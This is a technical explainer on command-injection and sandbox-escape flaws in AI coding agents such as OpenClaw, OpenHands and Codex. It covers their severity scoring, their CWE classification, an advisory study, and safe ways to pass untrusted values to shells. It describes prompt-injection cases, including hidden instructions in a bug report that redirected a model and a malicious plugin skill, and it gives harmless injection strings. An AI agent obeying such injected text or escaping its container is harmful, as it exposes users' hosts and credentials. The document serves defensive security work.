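FIRST also says that a component's scope includes anything that serves only that component, even if it has its own access rules, such as a database that only one application uses. A container that exists only to run one agent's commands is in much the same position, so harm that stays inside it leaves the scope unchanged. This counts against NVD's position, although the harm can seem to cross from one authority to another because the flawed request handler belongs to OpenHands' server and the injected command runs in a sandbox.

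The OpenHands advisory also warns that an attacker might escape the container if Docker is misconfigured, and NVD may have relied on this warning. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* says assessors should assume a vulnerable configuration only if it is reasonable, which excludes deliberately turning off security features, and should count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. The advisory names no ordinary OpenHands configuration that would let the command escape the container.

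An access key stolen from the OpenHands container doesn't justify a changed scope either, though it supports a high rating for confidentiality. This follows the reasoning in one of the guide's examples, where a flaw makes a web server reveal its administrator's password. The assessor counts only the loss of the password, because nothing in the description shows that the attacker can reach a place to use it. For an attacker who could not already run commands in the container, 8.8 therefore seems the best of the four scores, although neither GitHub nor NVD gave it.

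CVE-2025-53372, the flaw in node-code-sandbox-mcp that let a hostile container identifier run as a command on the host, has the opposite problem. OpenCVE's *node-code-sandbox-mcp has a Sandbox Escape via Command Injection* (2025) records a score of 7.5 with the scope unchanged. Changing only the scope would raise the score to 8.3.

FIRST's examples offer some support for scoring the scope as either unchanged or changed. If a hostile document makes a PDF reader damage other files on the same computer, FIRST counts the scope as unchanged, because the reader has no access rules separate from the operating system's. The server in node-code-sandbox-mcp was also an ordinary program on the host. However, FIRST counts the scope as changed when an application with its own security authority lets an attacker affect resources outside it, and when a virtual machine lets an attacker change files on its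 host. These examples fit node-code-sandbox-mcp better, because its purpose was to keep code inside a container.

Even a score of 8.3 would put the node-code-sandbox-mcp flaw below OpenClaw's PATH flaw at 8.8, although only the node-code-sandbox-mcp flaw reached the host. Unlike the attack on OpenClaw, the attack on node-code-sandbox-mcp needed no account but did need a user's involvement, and these two differences cancel out exactly in the formula. The whole gap between 8.8 and 7.5 comes from GitHub rating the attack's complexity as high. That rating is reasonable for an outsider who has to hope that a model follows hidden instructions. But an operator who patched in order of score would have fixed OpenClaw's flaw first, even though it was confined to the container.

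### How CVSS 4.0 separates the container from the host

CVSS 4.0, released in November 2023, replaces scope with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for any "subsequent system" that the attack also harms. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) describes a system as running code with a coherent function and set of security policies, and gives a containerised service as an example. Assessors treat two systems as one when one serves only the other.

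In most agent sandboxes, the vulnerable system is the orchestrator and its container. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) treats a virtual machine's host as a subsequent system, and the same should apply to a container's host.

Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53372 node-code-sandbox-mcp* gives CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 vectors for the flaw. The 3.1 vector lists the scope as unchanged, but the 4.0 vector ends in `SC:H/SI:H/SA:H`, which means high impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems outside the sandbox. A 4.0 vector for OpenClaw's PATH flaw would have "none" for all three, unless the operator had given the container access to the host.

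The 4.0 vector keeps the older vector's rating of high attack complexity, which may be a mistake. In CVSS 4.0, that metric covers only the effort of bypassing security measures. Conditions that make an attack succeed only some of the time belong under a new metric, attack requirements, which the vector sets to "none". The chance that a model ignores hidden instructions seems to fit the new metric better. FIRST wrote both definitions for older kinds of software.

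Neither version of CVSS fully settles how to score a flaw when some users are already allowed to cross the boundary. The developers of XWiki, which is wiki software, faced this problem before agents made it common. XWiki lets users with "programming right" do anything on the host. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor points out that a flaw that gives access to the host might therefore cross no boundary, but that it does cross one for every user without that right.

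### What the attacker could do before

The same difficulty applies to the OpenHands flaw. The advisory says that users may already tell the agent to execute commands, "but this bypasses the normal channels". A user who can ask the agent to run `echo MARK` seems to gain nothing by hiding the command in a file path.

FIRST's rules support this objection. An assessor should compare the attacker's access before and after the attack and count only what the attack adds. For example, if an attack lets someone change a file they could already read, only the integrity impact counts. If the attack adds nothing, all three impacts are "none" and the formula returns 0, however easy the attack is.

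A score therefore has to assume a particular attacker, and the vector describes that attacker only roughly. "Low" privileges means an ordinary account, but on one service such an account may run any command and on another it may only view files. Applied to different attackers, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives very different results for the OpenHands flaw:

| Attacker | What the injection adds | Calculated score |
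|---|---|---|
| A user who may run any command in their own container | Nothing | 0 |
| The same user, where the injected command leaves no usable record | The ability to deny having run it | 4.3 |
| An outsider whose web page makes a developer's browser send the request | Control of that developer's container | 7.5 |
| A user who may view changes but not run commands | Control of the container | 8.8 |

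Wiz reports that an OpenHands maintainer raised the outsider's attack. The outsider has no permission to run anything in the developer's container, so the objection that the user may already run commands does not apply. The score is lower than 8.8 because the attack requires the developer to visit the page and the outsider to know the conversation's identifier.

The Codex flaw also let an attacker who planted a malicious branch name obtain a colleague's GitHub token. The attacker may well have had a Codex account and permission to run commands in their own containers, but neither gave them access to that token.

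A user who may view changes but not run commands is hypothetical for OpenHands, whose advisory treats all authenticated users alike, but other products could easily have users who can't run commands. If an OpenClaw service ran one fixed command and let customers set only variables, CVE-2026-24763 would have let them take control of the container, and the official score of 8.8 would have been about right.

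### Skipped approval, missing records and secrets

Bypassing the "normal channels" can matter even when the attacker could run the same command openly, depending on what those channels were for.

A user who approves their own agent's commands gains nothing by bypassing the approval prompt, since they could have clicked "approve". The prompt protects them from the model's mistakes and from prompt injection. If a colleague must approve the command or company policy must allow it, bypassing that check lets the user run commands they otherwise couldn't. An assessor should then score the command injection like any other access control bypass.

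A flaw that hides who ran a command may also do harm, even if that user was allowed to run it. FIRST's CVSS 4.0 guide describes a system with several administrators, one of whom secretly lets an outsider in. That administrator has the authority to grant access, but the system keeps no log, so nobody can tell which of them did it. The guide counts this as harm to integrity, and applies the same reasoning when one user acts under the name of another with equal permissions.

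In OpenHands, the injected command went through the file-comparison code and bypassed the model, so it probably would not have appeared among the agent's actions in the conversation. The web server might still have logged the request. If no usable record remained, the flaw would score the 4.3 shown in the table, based on a low impact on integrity and no other harm. That score applies a CVSS 4.0 rule in the 3.1 formula, so it is only a rough guide.

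A flaw that exposes secrets may add little if the user can already run commands. The OpenHands advisory lists access keys among the things an attacker could read, but such a user can often print those keys anyway. An injection adds access to a secret only if the user's ordinary commands could not reach it. This could happen if the agent normally runs under a limited account and the injected command runs as root, or if the orchestrator removes the secret before the agent starts work. The injected command in Codex ran during setup, while the container was using the GitHub token to copy the repository.

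### When the objection holds

The objection that these flaws give users no new access holds when one person controls the agent, may run any command, and can already read and change everything in the container. The flaw must also not bypass anyone else's approval or logging. A developer who runs an agent alone on their own computer often meets these conditions, as long as the developer supplied the hostile value. If the value came from a repository or a web page, someone else with fewer permissions chose it, so the objection no longer holds.

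OpenClaw takes a similar position. In a June 2026 advisory, GitLab reproduces the project's statement that it trusts authenticated operators, installed plugins and features designed to run local commands. The project makes an exception when a flaw crosses a separate boundary, such as a policy, an approval, an allowlist, a sandbox or a login.

This test works well because it requires a named boundary. An operator who used PATH to inject a command into their own sandbox would have crossed no boundary, because the command stayed in the container where OpenClaw would have run it on request. Under the June statement, CVE-2026-24763 would hardly count as a vulnerability for that operator, despite its score of 8.8. It would count for customers of a service that allows only a fixed command, because the injection breaks the service's policy.

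The advisory that contains the statement, for the trash-program flaw (CVE-2026-53865), also passes the test, because the hostile search path came from the workspace and so may have come from an outsider the operator never chose to trust. The advisory's score is 7.1.

OpenClaw trusts every authenticated operator, but people who share a gateway may not trust each other with their files and keys. It also trusts installed plugins, which is a large assumption when they come from a public registry. An organisation in either position can't rely on OpenClaw's view of what counts as a vulnerability and should assess how severe these flaws are for its own users.

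FIRST says that a CVSS base score measures severity and should not be the only basis for judging risk. CVSS environmental metrics let operators replace the published ratings with ones that fit their own installation. If an OpenClaw sandbox contains only public code and the operator can rebuild it in minutes, low ratings for all three impacts would reduce the score from 8.8 to 6.3. If the container has access to the Docker socket, rating the scope as changed would raise the 8.8 to about 10.

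Developers still have good reason to fix the bug even if the user may already run commands. The same code usually mishandles harmless names that contain quotes or dollar signs. A later version might also let guests view changes but not run commands, and the old bug would then become a vulnerability even though its code hadn't changed.

### How likely is an attack?

The score also doesn't measure whether anyone is attacking the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a scheme for deciding how quickly to act. CISA publishes three of the judgements used in SSVC: whether exploitation is known, whether attackers could automate it, and whether it gives them partial or total control.

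| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | EPSS | Exploitation (CISA) | Technical impact (CISA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's PATH flaw, CVE-2026-24763 | 8.8 | 4.8% (June 2026) | None | Total |
| OpenHands' file paths, CVE-2026-33718 | 7.6 or 9.9 | 2.0% (October 2026) | None | Partial |
| node-code-sandbox-mcp's container identifiers, CVE-2025-53372 | 7.5 | 0.07% (July 2025) | Proof of concept | Total |

The figure for OpenClaw comes from OpenCVE (2026). According to OpenCVE and Wiz, none of the three flaws is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA judged that attackers could not easily automate any of them, which makes sense because the attacks need an account or a model that complies.

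The 2% estimate for the OpenHands flaw was higher than the estimates for about 81% of vulnerabilities in October 2026. These estimates can change quickly. Shodan's undated page gives the same flaw 0.2% and places it at the 44th percentile, so the estimate appears to have risen tenfold even though the flaw itself didn't change.

EPSS estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited somewhere in the world, using a model trained on attacks that security companies detect. An attack by a colleague who puts a hostile branch name in a private repository would probably never appear in that data. A low EPSS value is therefore little reassurance for a company whose main worry is its own users.

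CISA's judgements are also inconsistent. It rated the technical impact as total for OpenClaw and partial for OpenHands, although both flaws let an attacker run any command inside a container and OpenHands ran it as root. On 27 March 2026, CISA also recorded exploitation of the OpenHands flaw as "none", which normally means that there is no known exploitation or public demonstration. However, the advisory published two days earlier included an example of a hostile path, and NVD labelled the advisory as containing an exploit, so "proof of concept" would have been more accurate.

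SSVC still has an advantage for these flaws because each organisation takes its own circumstances into account and doesn't have to agree with others on whether the right score is 7.6 or 9.9. A company whose customers share an agent service might patch the same day, while a developer working alone on trusted code could reasonably wait for the next regular update.

### When a flaw has no CVE or no second assessment

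All of these schemes depend on someone creating a public record. The Codex flaw appears to have no CVE number, although OpenAI gave it the most urgent rating in its own system. Companies often don't request CVE numbers for flaws in hosted services, because they can fix their own servers and customers have no update to install.

Anyone who used Codex on a shared repository before the repair may still want to replace GitHub tokens and look for unexpected access. The flaw has no CVE, so it has no EPSS estimate or CISA assessment, and the tools that warn companies about vulnerabilities are likely to miss it. There is also no public vector for outsiders to question, as there is for OpenHands. OpenAI's rating can't be compared with a CVSS score because the judgements behind it are not public.

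A CVE record can also lack an independent assessment. The project or company that reports a flaw often supplies the first score, and NVD used to add its own routinely. In April 2026, NIST announced that it could no longer do this for every entry. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to MeriTalk, and were nearly a third higher again in early 2026. NIST analysed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any previous year, but was still falling behind.

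Under the new policy, which eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* dates to 15 April, NVD still lists every CVE. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) describes the three groups that NIST now analyses first:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
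- flaws in software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical, which includes operating systems and "container environments"

NVD marks everything else "Not Scheduled". According to ExecutiveGov, it has also moved the backlog of entries from before 1 March into this category, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has given one.

Container software such as Docker probably belongs to the critical group. An agent that only starts containers may not, and many agent projects are too new or small to be on a list of government software. For those projects, the maintainers' own score may be the only one users see. Maintainers know their code best, but they also decide who counts as trusted, and the severity of these flaws depends heavily on that decision.

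NVD's analysis also identifies affected products in a standard form that scanning tools can match against installed software. This was useful for OpenClaw because the project had changed its name. The CVE record lists only `clawdbot` as an affected product, while OpenCVE's history shows the identifier for `openclaw` appearing eleven days after that record, on 13 February 2026.

NVD scored the OpenHands flaw 9.9, probably before its policy changed, since Positive Technologies listed the same score by 10 April. Under the current rules, NVD might not have added its own score to GitHub's 7.6. Readers would then have been spared a score that seems too high, but they would also have lost a reason to check the vectors, because there would have been no disagreement between the scores. OpenCVE lists NVD's analysis of the node-code-sandbox-mcp flaw as "Deferred", so that record still has only the 7.5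 score, which is based on an unchanged scope even though the command ran on the host.

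## How are these flaws classified, and how common are they?

A severity score describes one flaw, but counting flaws of the same kind requires a shared label. Researchers usually take that label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software mistakes maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. Unlike a CVE number, a CWE number identifies a type of mistake. People label similar flaws in agent sandboxes so differently that a search for any single CWE number misses many of them. A study of 470 OpenClaw advisories avoids this problem by using its own categories, but it has no separate category for command injection in containers.

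### The categories that apply

MITRE's *CWE-77* covers programs that build a command partly from outside input and fail to neutralise text that could change the command's meaning. The command can be in any language that a program interprets. *CWE-78*, one level below *CWE-77*, covers injection into operating system commands, including the shell injections in OpenClaw, OpenHands and Codex.

MITRE's *CWE-88*, also classified under CWE-77, covers argument injection. Its definition refers to a command string, so read literally, it would exclude an argument list such as `["cat", "--version"]`. MITRE seems to apply it more widely, since one of its examples is a Python tool that avoided shell injection when it ran Git but still accepted input beginning with a dash.

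MITRE classifies search-path hijacking under two CWE numbers and warns that people often confuse them. CWE-426 applies when an attacker can change the search path itself, and CWE-427 applies when the attacker can't change the path but can write to a directory on it. OpenClaw's `safeBins` setting first trusted directories from the gateway's PATH, which fits CWE-426. It later trusted a fixed list of directories, which fits CWE-427 because ordinary users might be able to write to some of them.

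CWE-427 also covers empty entries in PATH, which some systems treat as the current directory. A program can create one by accident when it joins an empty variable to the path. OpenClaw's repaired script puts `${OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH}:` in front of PATH, so it would add an empty entry if it ever ran with that variable empty.

MITRE's CWE-15 applies when an outsider can control a system setting. The category is very general, and MITRE warns that any set of examples will be incomplete. CWE-22 covers path traversal.

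MITRE's *CWE-184* covers protections that rely on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, which MITRE notes can lead to CWE-78. In MITRE's example from an AI agent platform, file paths containing `/./` got past a denylist, which made command injection possible.

This table matches each category with a case:

| Category | The mistake | Case |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-77, command injection in any language | Outside input changes a command that a program builds | Hidden text in a bug report that redirected the GitHub assistant's model |
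| CWE-78, operating-system command injection | Outside input changes a command for the operating system | OpenClaw's PATH value, CVE-2026-24763 |
| CWE-88, argument injection | Outside input becomes an extra argument or option | A package name that pip reads as an option, CVE-2026-12530 |
| CWE-426, untrusted search path | An attacker can change the search path | `safeBins` trusting directories from the gateway's PATH |
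| CWE-427, uncontrolled search path element | An attacker can write to a directory on a fixed path | `safeBins` trusting `/usr/local/bin` |
| CWE-15, external control of a setting | An outsider can change a system setting | A `.env` file that sets variables for OpenClaw, CVE-2026-41294 |
| CWE-22, path traversal | A path can lead outside the permitted directory | llm-sandbox's copy destinations |
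| CWE-184, incomplete denylist | A list of forbidden inputs has gaps | OpenClaw's list of blocked environment variables |

The published labels for CVE-2026-24763 and CVE-2026-41294 match the table. The table's other classifications come from applying MITRE's definitions to the published descriptions of the flaws, and some flaws would fit more than one row.

### What people mean by "command injection"

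According to MITRE, "command injection" most often means CWE-78, but some people use it for any flaw that lets an attacker run commands. This can include flaws in programs that accept whole commands by design but fail to check who may send them. MITRE suggests that the underlying mistake in such programs may be missing or incorrect authorisation. Cursor had this kind of flaw, as the editor let the agent run `export` without the approval it should have required. MITRE removed the phrase "command injection" from CWE-77's official name in version 5.0 of the catalogue, dated 28 October 2026, but kept it as an alternative term.

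CWE-1427, the category below CWE-77 that covers prompt injection, broadens the meaning of "command injection" further. MITRE reasons that a prompt acts as a command to the model. In its example, a program inserts a user's text into a question for a chatbot, and the user adds an instruction to write a poem about parrots. The flaw is the same as OpenClaw's with PATH, except that a model, rather than a shell, interprets the text.

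The attack on the GitHub assistant could therefore be classified in two ways. CWE-1427 fits the hidden instructions that the model followed. CWE-78 arguably fits the terminal tool that then ran an outsider's commands, because MITRE includes programs that pass on a whole command when their developers did not foresee how an outsider might supply it.

### Similar flaws, different numbers

OpenClaw's PATH flaw and the flaw in node-code-sandbox-mcp both came from inserting a value into text that a shell parsed. The official record labels OpenClaw's flaw CWE-78, while OpenCVE lists the node-code-sandbox-mcp flaw as CWE-77. GitHub issued both CVE numbers, so the difference doesn't come from two organisations following different rules. CWE-78 fits both flaws better, and MITRE says people often choose CWE-77 by mistake when they mean CWE-78.

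The labels for flaws involving environment variables vary more. One such flaw was a gap in OpenClaw's denylist, fixed in March 2026. According to OSV, VulnCheck, the security company that issued the CVE record, labelled it CWE-668, "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere", a very broad category for making something available to a party who shouldn't have it. Exploit Intel's *CWE-15*, a list of flaws labelled CWE-15, includes three other OpenClaw flaws involving environment variables, which concerned `.env` files, workspace settings and inconsistent filtering.

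CWE-184 would describe the March gap more precisely than CWE-668, because OpenClaw's list of forbidden variables was incomplete. One of MITRE's examples for CWE-184 is a product that protected a list of variables but accidentally left out a dangerous one. The catalogue's structure and gaps may partly explain the poor choice. MITRE acknowledges that the catalogue lacks specific entries related to search paths, and its simplified hierarchy puts both CWE-426 and CWE-427 directly under CWE-668, so someone classifying a hostile variable could easily settle on the more general CWE-668.

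These choices have a large effect on counts. Of the six flaws just mentioned, with the labels given above:

- A search for CWE-78 finds one, OpenClaw's PATH flaw.
- A search for CWE-77 and everything below it finds two, but it also brings in prompt injection and flaws in unrelated command languages.
- A search for CWE-15 finds three. Exploit Intel lists 58 flaws under this number, including one in a backup program and one that lets an administrator turn off a security product.
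- A search for CWE-668 finds one, the gap in OpenClaw's denylist.

Counting only CWE-78 records would understate how often environment variables cause trouble in agents. Adding up several categories could count the same record twice, because a record can have more than one CWE number. For a reliable count, someone has to read each description and decide what went wrong.

### Where the wider lists put them

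OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, groups CWE numbers into larger categories. In its 2025 list for web applications, a hostile PATH value could belong to three of them:

- If a shell parses part of the value as a command, the flaw is CWE-77 or one of its subtypes, and CWE-77 belongs to "Injection".
- If the value makes the system find an attacker's program, the flaw is CWE-426, which belongs to "Software or Data Integrity Failures".
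- If the problem is that an outsider could set the variable at all, the flaw is CWE-15, which belongs to "Security Misconfiguration".

OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, has a closer match in ASI05, "Unexpected Code Execution". The category is named for a result, so it can include different causes, such as a hostile branch name, a substituted program or a manipulated model. This breadth is useful for discussing risk with people who run agents, but it does little to help a developer find the line of code to fix.

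In April 2026, MITRE also added *General Software Weaknesses*, a group of weaknesses that are common in ordinary software and often appear in products that use AI. It includes CWE-22, CWE-77 and CWE-78. It omits argument injection, both search-path categories, CWE-15 and CWE-184, all of which fit known flaws in agents. MITRE expects to update the group often, so these omissions are only weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

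For software in general, there is better evidence that command injection is common. CWE-77 was on MITRE's annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses every year from 2021 to 2025. MITRE also notes that command injection is common in wrapper programs, whose main purpose is to start other programs. An agent's orchestrator does much the same when it starts commands in a container.

### The study of 470 OpenClaw advisories

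Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by where an attacker interacts with the system, using ten "attack surfaces", and by how far the attack has progressed, using six stages that run from getting hostile material into the system to causing the final harm. Five of the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added the sixth, "context manipulation", in which an attacker changes what the model treats as true without running any code.

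They studied some of the flaws closely by comparing the code before and after the repair. They don't explain how they chose a surface for an advisory that fitted two, or report whether a second person would have made the same choices. Their counts cover the surfaces but not the stages:

| Attack surface | What it includes | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections to OpenClaw's central service | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
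| Channel input | Messages from services such as Telegram and Slack | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Exec policy | Checks on which commands may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | Requests to run commands, use a browser or handle files | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | The Docker sandbox and its settings | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | Extensions from third parties | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
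| Agent context | Text that the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Host operating system | The host's shell, files and network | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Model provider | The connection to the company that runs the model | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

By April, the gateway and the messaging channels together accounted for just over half of the advisories, and the container boundary for about one in twelve. The container boundary's advisories were nearly as likely to be high or critical (16 of 39, or 41%) as the gateway's (54 of 121, or 45%).

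The exec policy's share fell by almost eight percentage points between the two counts, even though its advisories rose from 46 to 77. Advisories about other parts of OpenClaw accumulated faster, and those about messaging channels more than tripled. The shares therefore depend partly on where researchers were looking.

Parts of the paper's text still use the February figures, for example 35 advisories for messaging channels and 40 for the gateway, so the table is the better source for totals. The text also puts 57 advisories under tool dispatch, 17 of them about sandbox isolation. The table's February column splits the same total into 40 for tool dispatch and 17 for the container boundary. The researchers therefore appear to have counted the same 17 advisories under tool dispatch in the text and under the container boundary in the table.

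### How many involved injection in a container?

The researchers define the container boundary mainly by the settings that OpenClaw passes to Docker, such as bind mounts and network access, so the 39 container advisories are not a count of command injections in containers. CVE-2026-24763 could belong in this category because it affected the Docker sandbox, or under tool dispatch because it arose when OpenClaw carried out a request to run a command. The stages don't determine which category fits, because the researchers link the container boundary only to gaining greater privileges and causing final harm, and a command injected through PATH might do neither.

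Advisories about environment variables aren't counted separately either. The researchers mention variables as one of several ways to get around the exec policy, alongside flaws in how OpenClaw analysed the text of commands. Some of the 77 exec policy advisories must therefore concern variables, but the total doesn't show how many. Other advisories about variables may be counted under plugins and skills, since a skill's settings could also supply hostile variables.

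In the February data, the paper attributes eight of the 190 advisories (about 4%) to path traversal in OpenClaw's handling of files and processes. Another eight involved unchecked text that OpenClaw put into service definitions or scheduled-task scripts on the host. Neither group is limited to containers, and the paper doesn't update these figures for April.

### What advisory counts measure

Advisories cover only flaws that someone has found and reported, so their number depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist. OpenClaw attracted exceptional attention. Suwansathit and colleagues report that it gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of interest) within weeks of its January relaunch, before it had a mature process for handling security reports.

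The advisories came in three waves. First, a coordinated audit produced 73 in 17 days, or about four a day. The rate rose to between twelve and thirteen a day from 17 to 28 February, then fell to about five a day until mid-April. The tripling within weeks more likely reflects an increase in the number of people searching for flaws than changes to OpenClaw's code, although the code was changing throughout this period.

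Some mistakes also produce many more advisories than others. OpenClaw identified people by names they could change, and repeating this error across messaging services led to thirteen of the February advisories. Gaps in its denylist of environment variables led to another series. By contrast, node-code-sandbox-mcp received a single CVE for a mistake that its developers had to fix throughout the project. A count of advisories would make OpenClaw look far worse than a project that reported all its related flaws together.

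The study doesn't measure how many of the 470 flaws attackers used, or how many installations were exposed. It does describe one malicious skill in OpenClaw's public registry, which posed as a tool for financial data. Its instructions claimed that users first had to install another program, which was malicious. The attack relied on the agent to repeat the instructions and the user to follow them, so it needed no shell injection or hostile path.

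### Evidence from other agents

Studies of other agents give some idea of whether OpenClaw is unusual, but they don't provide a rate comparable with its figures. Eykholt and colleagues asked whether commercial agents, which usually go through stricter reviews, had fewer weaknesses than open-source ones. They ran commands in the containers of both products they tested. One product was a platform for building agents that let users run commands by design, so the main problem there was weak isolation.

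The GitHub assistant is a better example of a familiar mistake, the incomplete denylist (CWE-184). The product had a formal review process, but its developers blocked one option that lets a file-search program start other programs and missed another with a similar effect.

Two products are too few to estimate how common such flaws are. Even if only 22% of all products had a particular flaw, two picked at random would both have it about 5% of the time. And nothing suggests that the researchers' team, which regularly tests its own company's products and those of others, chose these two to represent the whole market.

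Pasquini and colleagues used a larger sample, the 12 agents for security testing, but counted all routes to the host together. Their result is evidence that isolation was often weak in this group, but it doesn't show how many of the agents were vulnerable to command injection through a file path, branch name or environment variable.

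## How should software pass untrusted values to a command?

It is usually safest to check that an untrusted value has the expected form, then pass it to the program in an argument list that no shell parses. If a command needs a shell, a developer can pass the value separately from the command string or quote it. Inspecting the finished command for signs of an attack is a much weaker defence.

### One directory name, five implementations

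Suppose an orchestrator lists the contents of a directory in the container, and an outsider has given a directory this name, which Linux permits:

`my logs$(echo MARK)`

A correct program lists that directory's contents. The Python fragments below show five attempts, with the directory's name in the variable `name`. Each fragment completes an argument list that begins with `docker exec box`, so no shell on the host parses it.

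1. Pasted text: `["sh", "-c", "ls " + name]`. The container's shell receives `ls my logs$(echo MARK)`. It runs `echo` and inserts the output, and `ls` looks for two directories, `my` and `logsMARK`.
2. Pasted text in double quotes: `["sh", "-c", 'ls "' + name + '"']`. The shell receives `ls "my logs$(echo MARK)"`. The name now stays in one piece, but the shell still runs `echo`, and `ls` looks for `my logsMARK`.
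3. A quoting function: `["sh", "-c", "ls " + shlex.quote(name)]`. The shell receives `ls 'my logs$(echo MARK)'`, and `ls` finds the right directory.
4. A constant script: `["sh", "-c", 'ls "$1"', "sh", name]`. The shell parses only `ls "$1"`, which is the same for every directory. The name arrives as a separate argument, and the shell puts it in place of `$1` after parsing the script. (The second `"sh"` fills `$0`, which holds the shell's own name.)
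5. An argument list without a shell: `["ls", name]`. Docker starts `ls` directly and hands it the name unchanged.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second implementation in context-sync, a server that gives agents a Git tool. Its code put a file path between double quotes in a command that it passed to `execSync`. The paper also describes a file path pasted into shell commands in bytebot, a popular agent that operates a desktop inside a Docker container. Those commands began with `sudo`, so an injected command could run as root in the container.

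A quoting function also has to handle values that contain single quotes. Python's function turns `it's` into `'it'"'"'s'`. The shell reads this as three adjoining pieces: `it` in single quotes, a single quote in double quotes, and `s` in single quotes. Developers who write their own quoting code can easily get this wrong, which is a good reason to use the library's function.

OpenClaw's repair for its PATH flaw is a constant script, with the environment variable `OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH` in the role of `$1`.

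### Names that begin with a dash, and further shells

The last three implementations pass the hostile name correctly, but each has limits:

| Implementation | Does the shell run `echo`? | Does a directory named `--version` act as an option? | What happens if another shell parses the value later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | Yes | Yes, unless `--` comes before it | Injection is possible in both shells |
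| Pasted text in double quotes | Yes | Yes, unless `--` comes before it | Injection is possible in both shells |
| Quoting function | No | Yes, unless `--` comes before it | Safe only if the code quotes once for each shell |
| Constant script | No | Yes, unless `--` comes before it | Injection is possible if the script pastes the value into another command string |
| Argument list without a shell | No | Yes, unless `--` comes before it | Injection is possible if the program passes the value to a shell |

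Many Unix programs treat `--` as the end of their options, so `["ls", "--", name]` lists a directory even if its name is `--version`. For a relative path, a developer can also put `./` in front of the name.

Neither method works everywhere. In `git checkout`, `--` separates branches from files, so `git checkout -- main` makes Git look for a file named `main` to restore instead of switching to that branch. A developer therefore has to know how the receiving program interprets its arguments.

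The documentation for Python's *shlex*, the module that contains the quoting function, has an example with a second shell. It runs `ls` on another computer through `ssh`, which hands its command to a shell there. The code quotes the file name for the remote shell, then quotes the whole command again for the local one. For the directory above, the result is:

`ssh server 'ls '"'"'my logs$(echo MARK)'"'"''`

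Few reviewers could check this line by eye. An argument list is simpler because it removes the local shell: `["ssh", "server", "ls -- " + shlex.quote(name)]`. Only the remote shell then parses the name, so the code quotes it once.

If a Python developer passes a list but also sets `shell=True`, then on Unix-like systems the shell runs only the first item as a command and treats the remaining items as arguments to the shell itself. `subprocess.run(["ls", name], shell=True)` therefore runs plain `ls` and lists the current directory, whatever `name` contains. The mistake is easy to miss because the call looks like the recommended form and produces plausible output.

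Windows may run batch files in a shell even when the program supplies an argument list. According to Python's documentation, the shell may then parse arguments that nobody has escaped. The documentation suggests `shell=True` for this case, the reverse of the usual advice, because Python then escapes special characters. `shlex.quote()` is not a substitute because it works only for Unix shells. The batch file problem could affect an orchestrator on a Windows computer even if its containers run Linux.

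### Which implementation to choose

An argument list without a shell is the best default, because it doesn't depend on anyone quoting values correctly or knowing how many shells will parse them. Python's documentation recommends the language's quoting function only where a list is impossible. If an interface accepts only a single string, `shlex.join()` can build one from a list and quote each item.

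A constant script suits commands that need a shell feature, such as a pipe, but whose structure never changes. It is easier to review than quoting because the reviewer can read the complete script in the source code.

Unlike other untrusted values, the model's own command is meant to run as a command, so quoting the whole text as one word would stop it from working. The orchestrator can still avoid adding other values to it. For example, it can keep a directory name out of the command string by setting the working directory with Docker's `-w` option, instead of putting `cd` and the name before the model's text, as many developers would.

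### Checking the value as well

Validation means checking that a value has the expected form before using it. It can prevent problems that quoting and argument lists do not, such as a leading dash or a path that leads outside the permitted directory. Sun and colleagues describe a server, lanhu-mcp, that took a project number from a web address and used it in a file path without checking that it was a number, so an attacker could supply a path instead and reach other files. Accepting only digits would have prevented this.

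Container identifiers are also easy to check. This pattern expresses Docker's rule for container names:

`[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9_.-]*`

The check must apply to the whole value. With this pattern, Python's `re.match()` accepts `box;echo MARK` after matching only `box`, because it requires a match only at the start of the text. `re.fullmatch()` rejects the whole string.

A correctly formed identifier can still belong to someone else's container. An orchestrator that creates its own containers can keep a list of them for each user and accept only identifiers on that user's list. This prevents injection through the identifier and stops a manipulated model from removing another user's container.

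Branch names are harder to check because Git permits so many characters. A pattern limited to English letters, digits and a few symbols would reject a legitimate branch such as `añadir-búsqueda`. Checking that the branch exists wouldn't have stopped the attack on Codex, because the hostile branch was real.

The orchestrator can avoid passing an untrusted branch name to a command by looking up the branch's commit. It gets a list of all branches and their latest commits (recorded versions) from Git, finds the requested name by comparing plain text, and uses the commit's identifier in later commands. Git generates that identifier from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so it can't contain shell syntax or begin with a dash. Adding an agent's work to the branch still requires the name, which the orchestrator should pass in an argument list.

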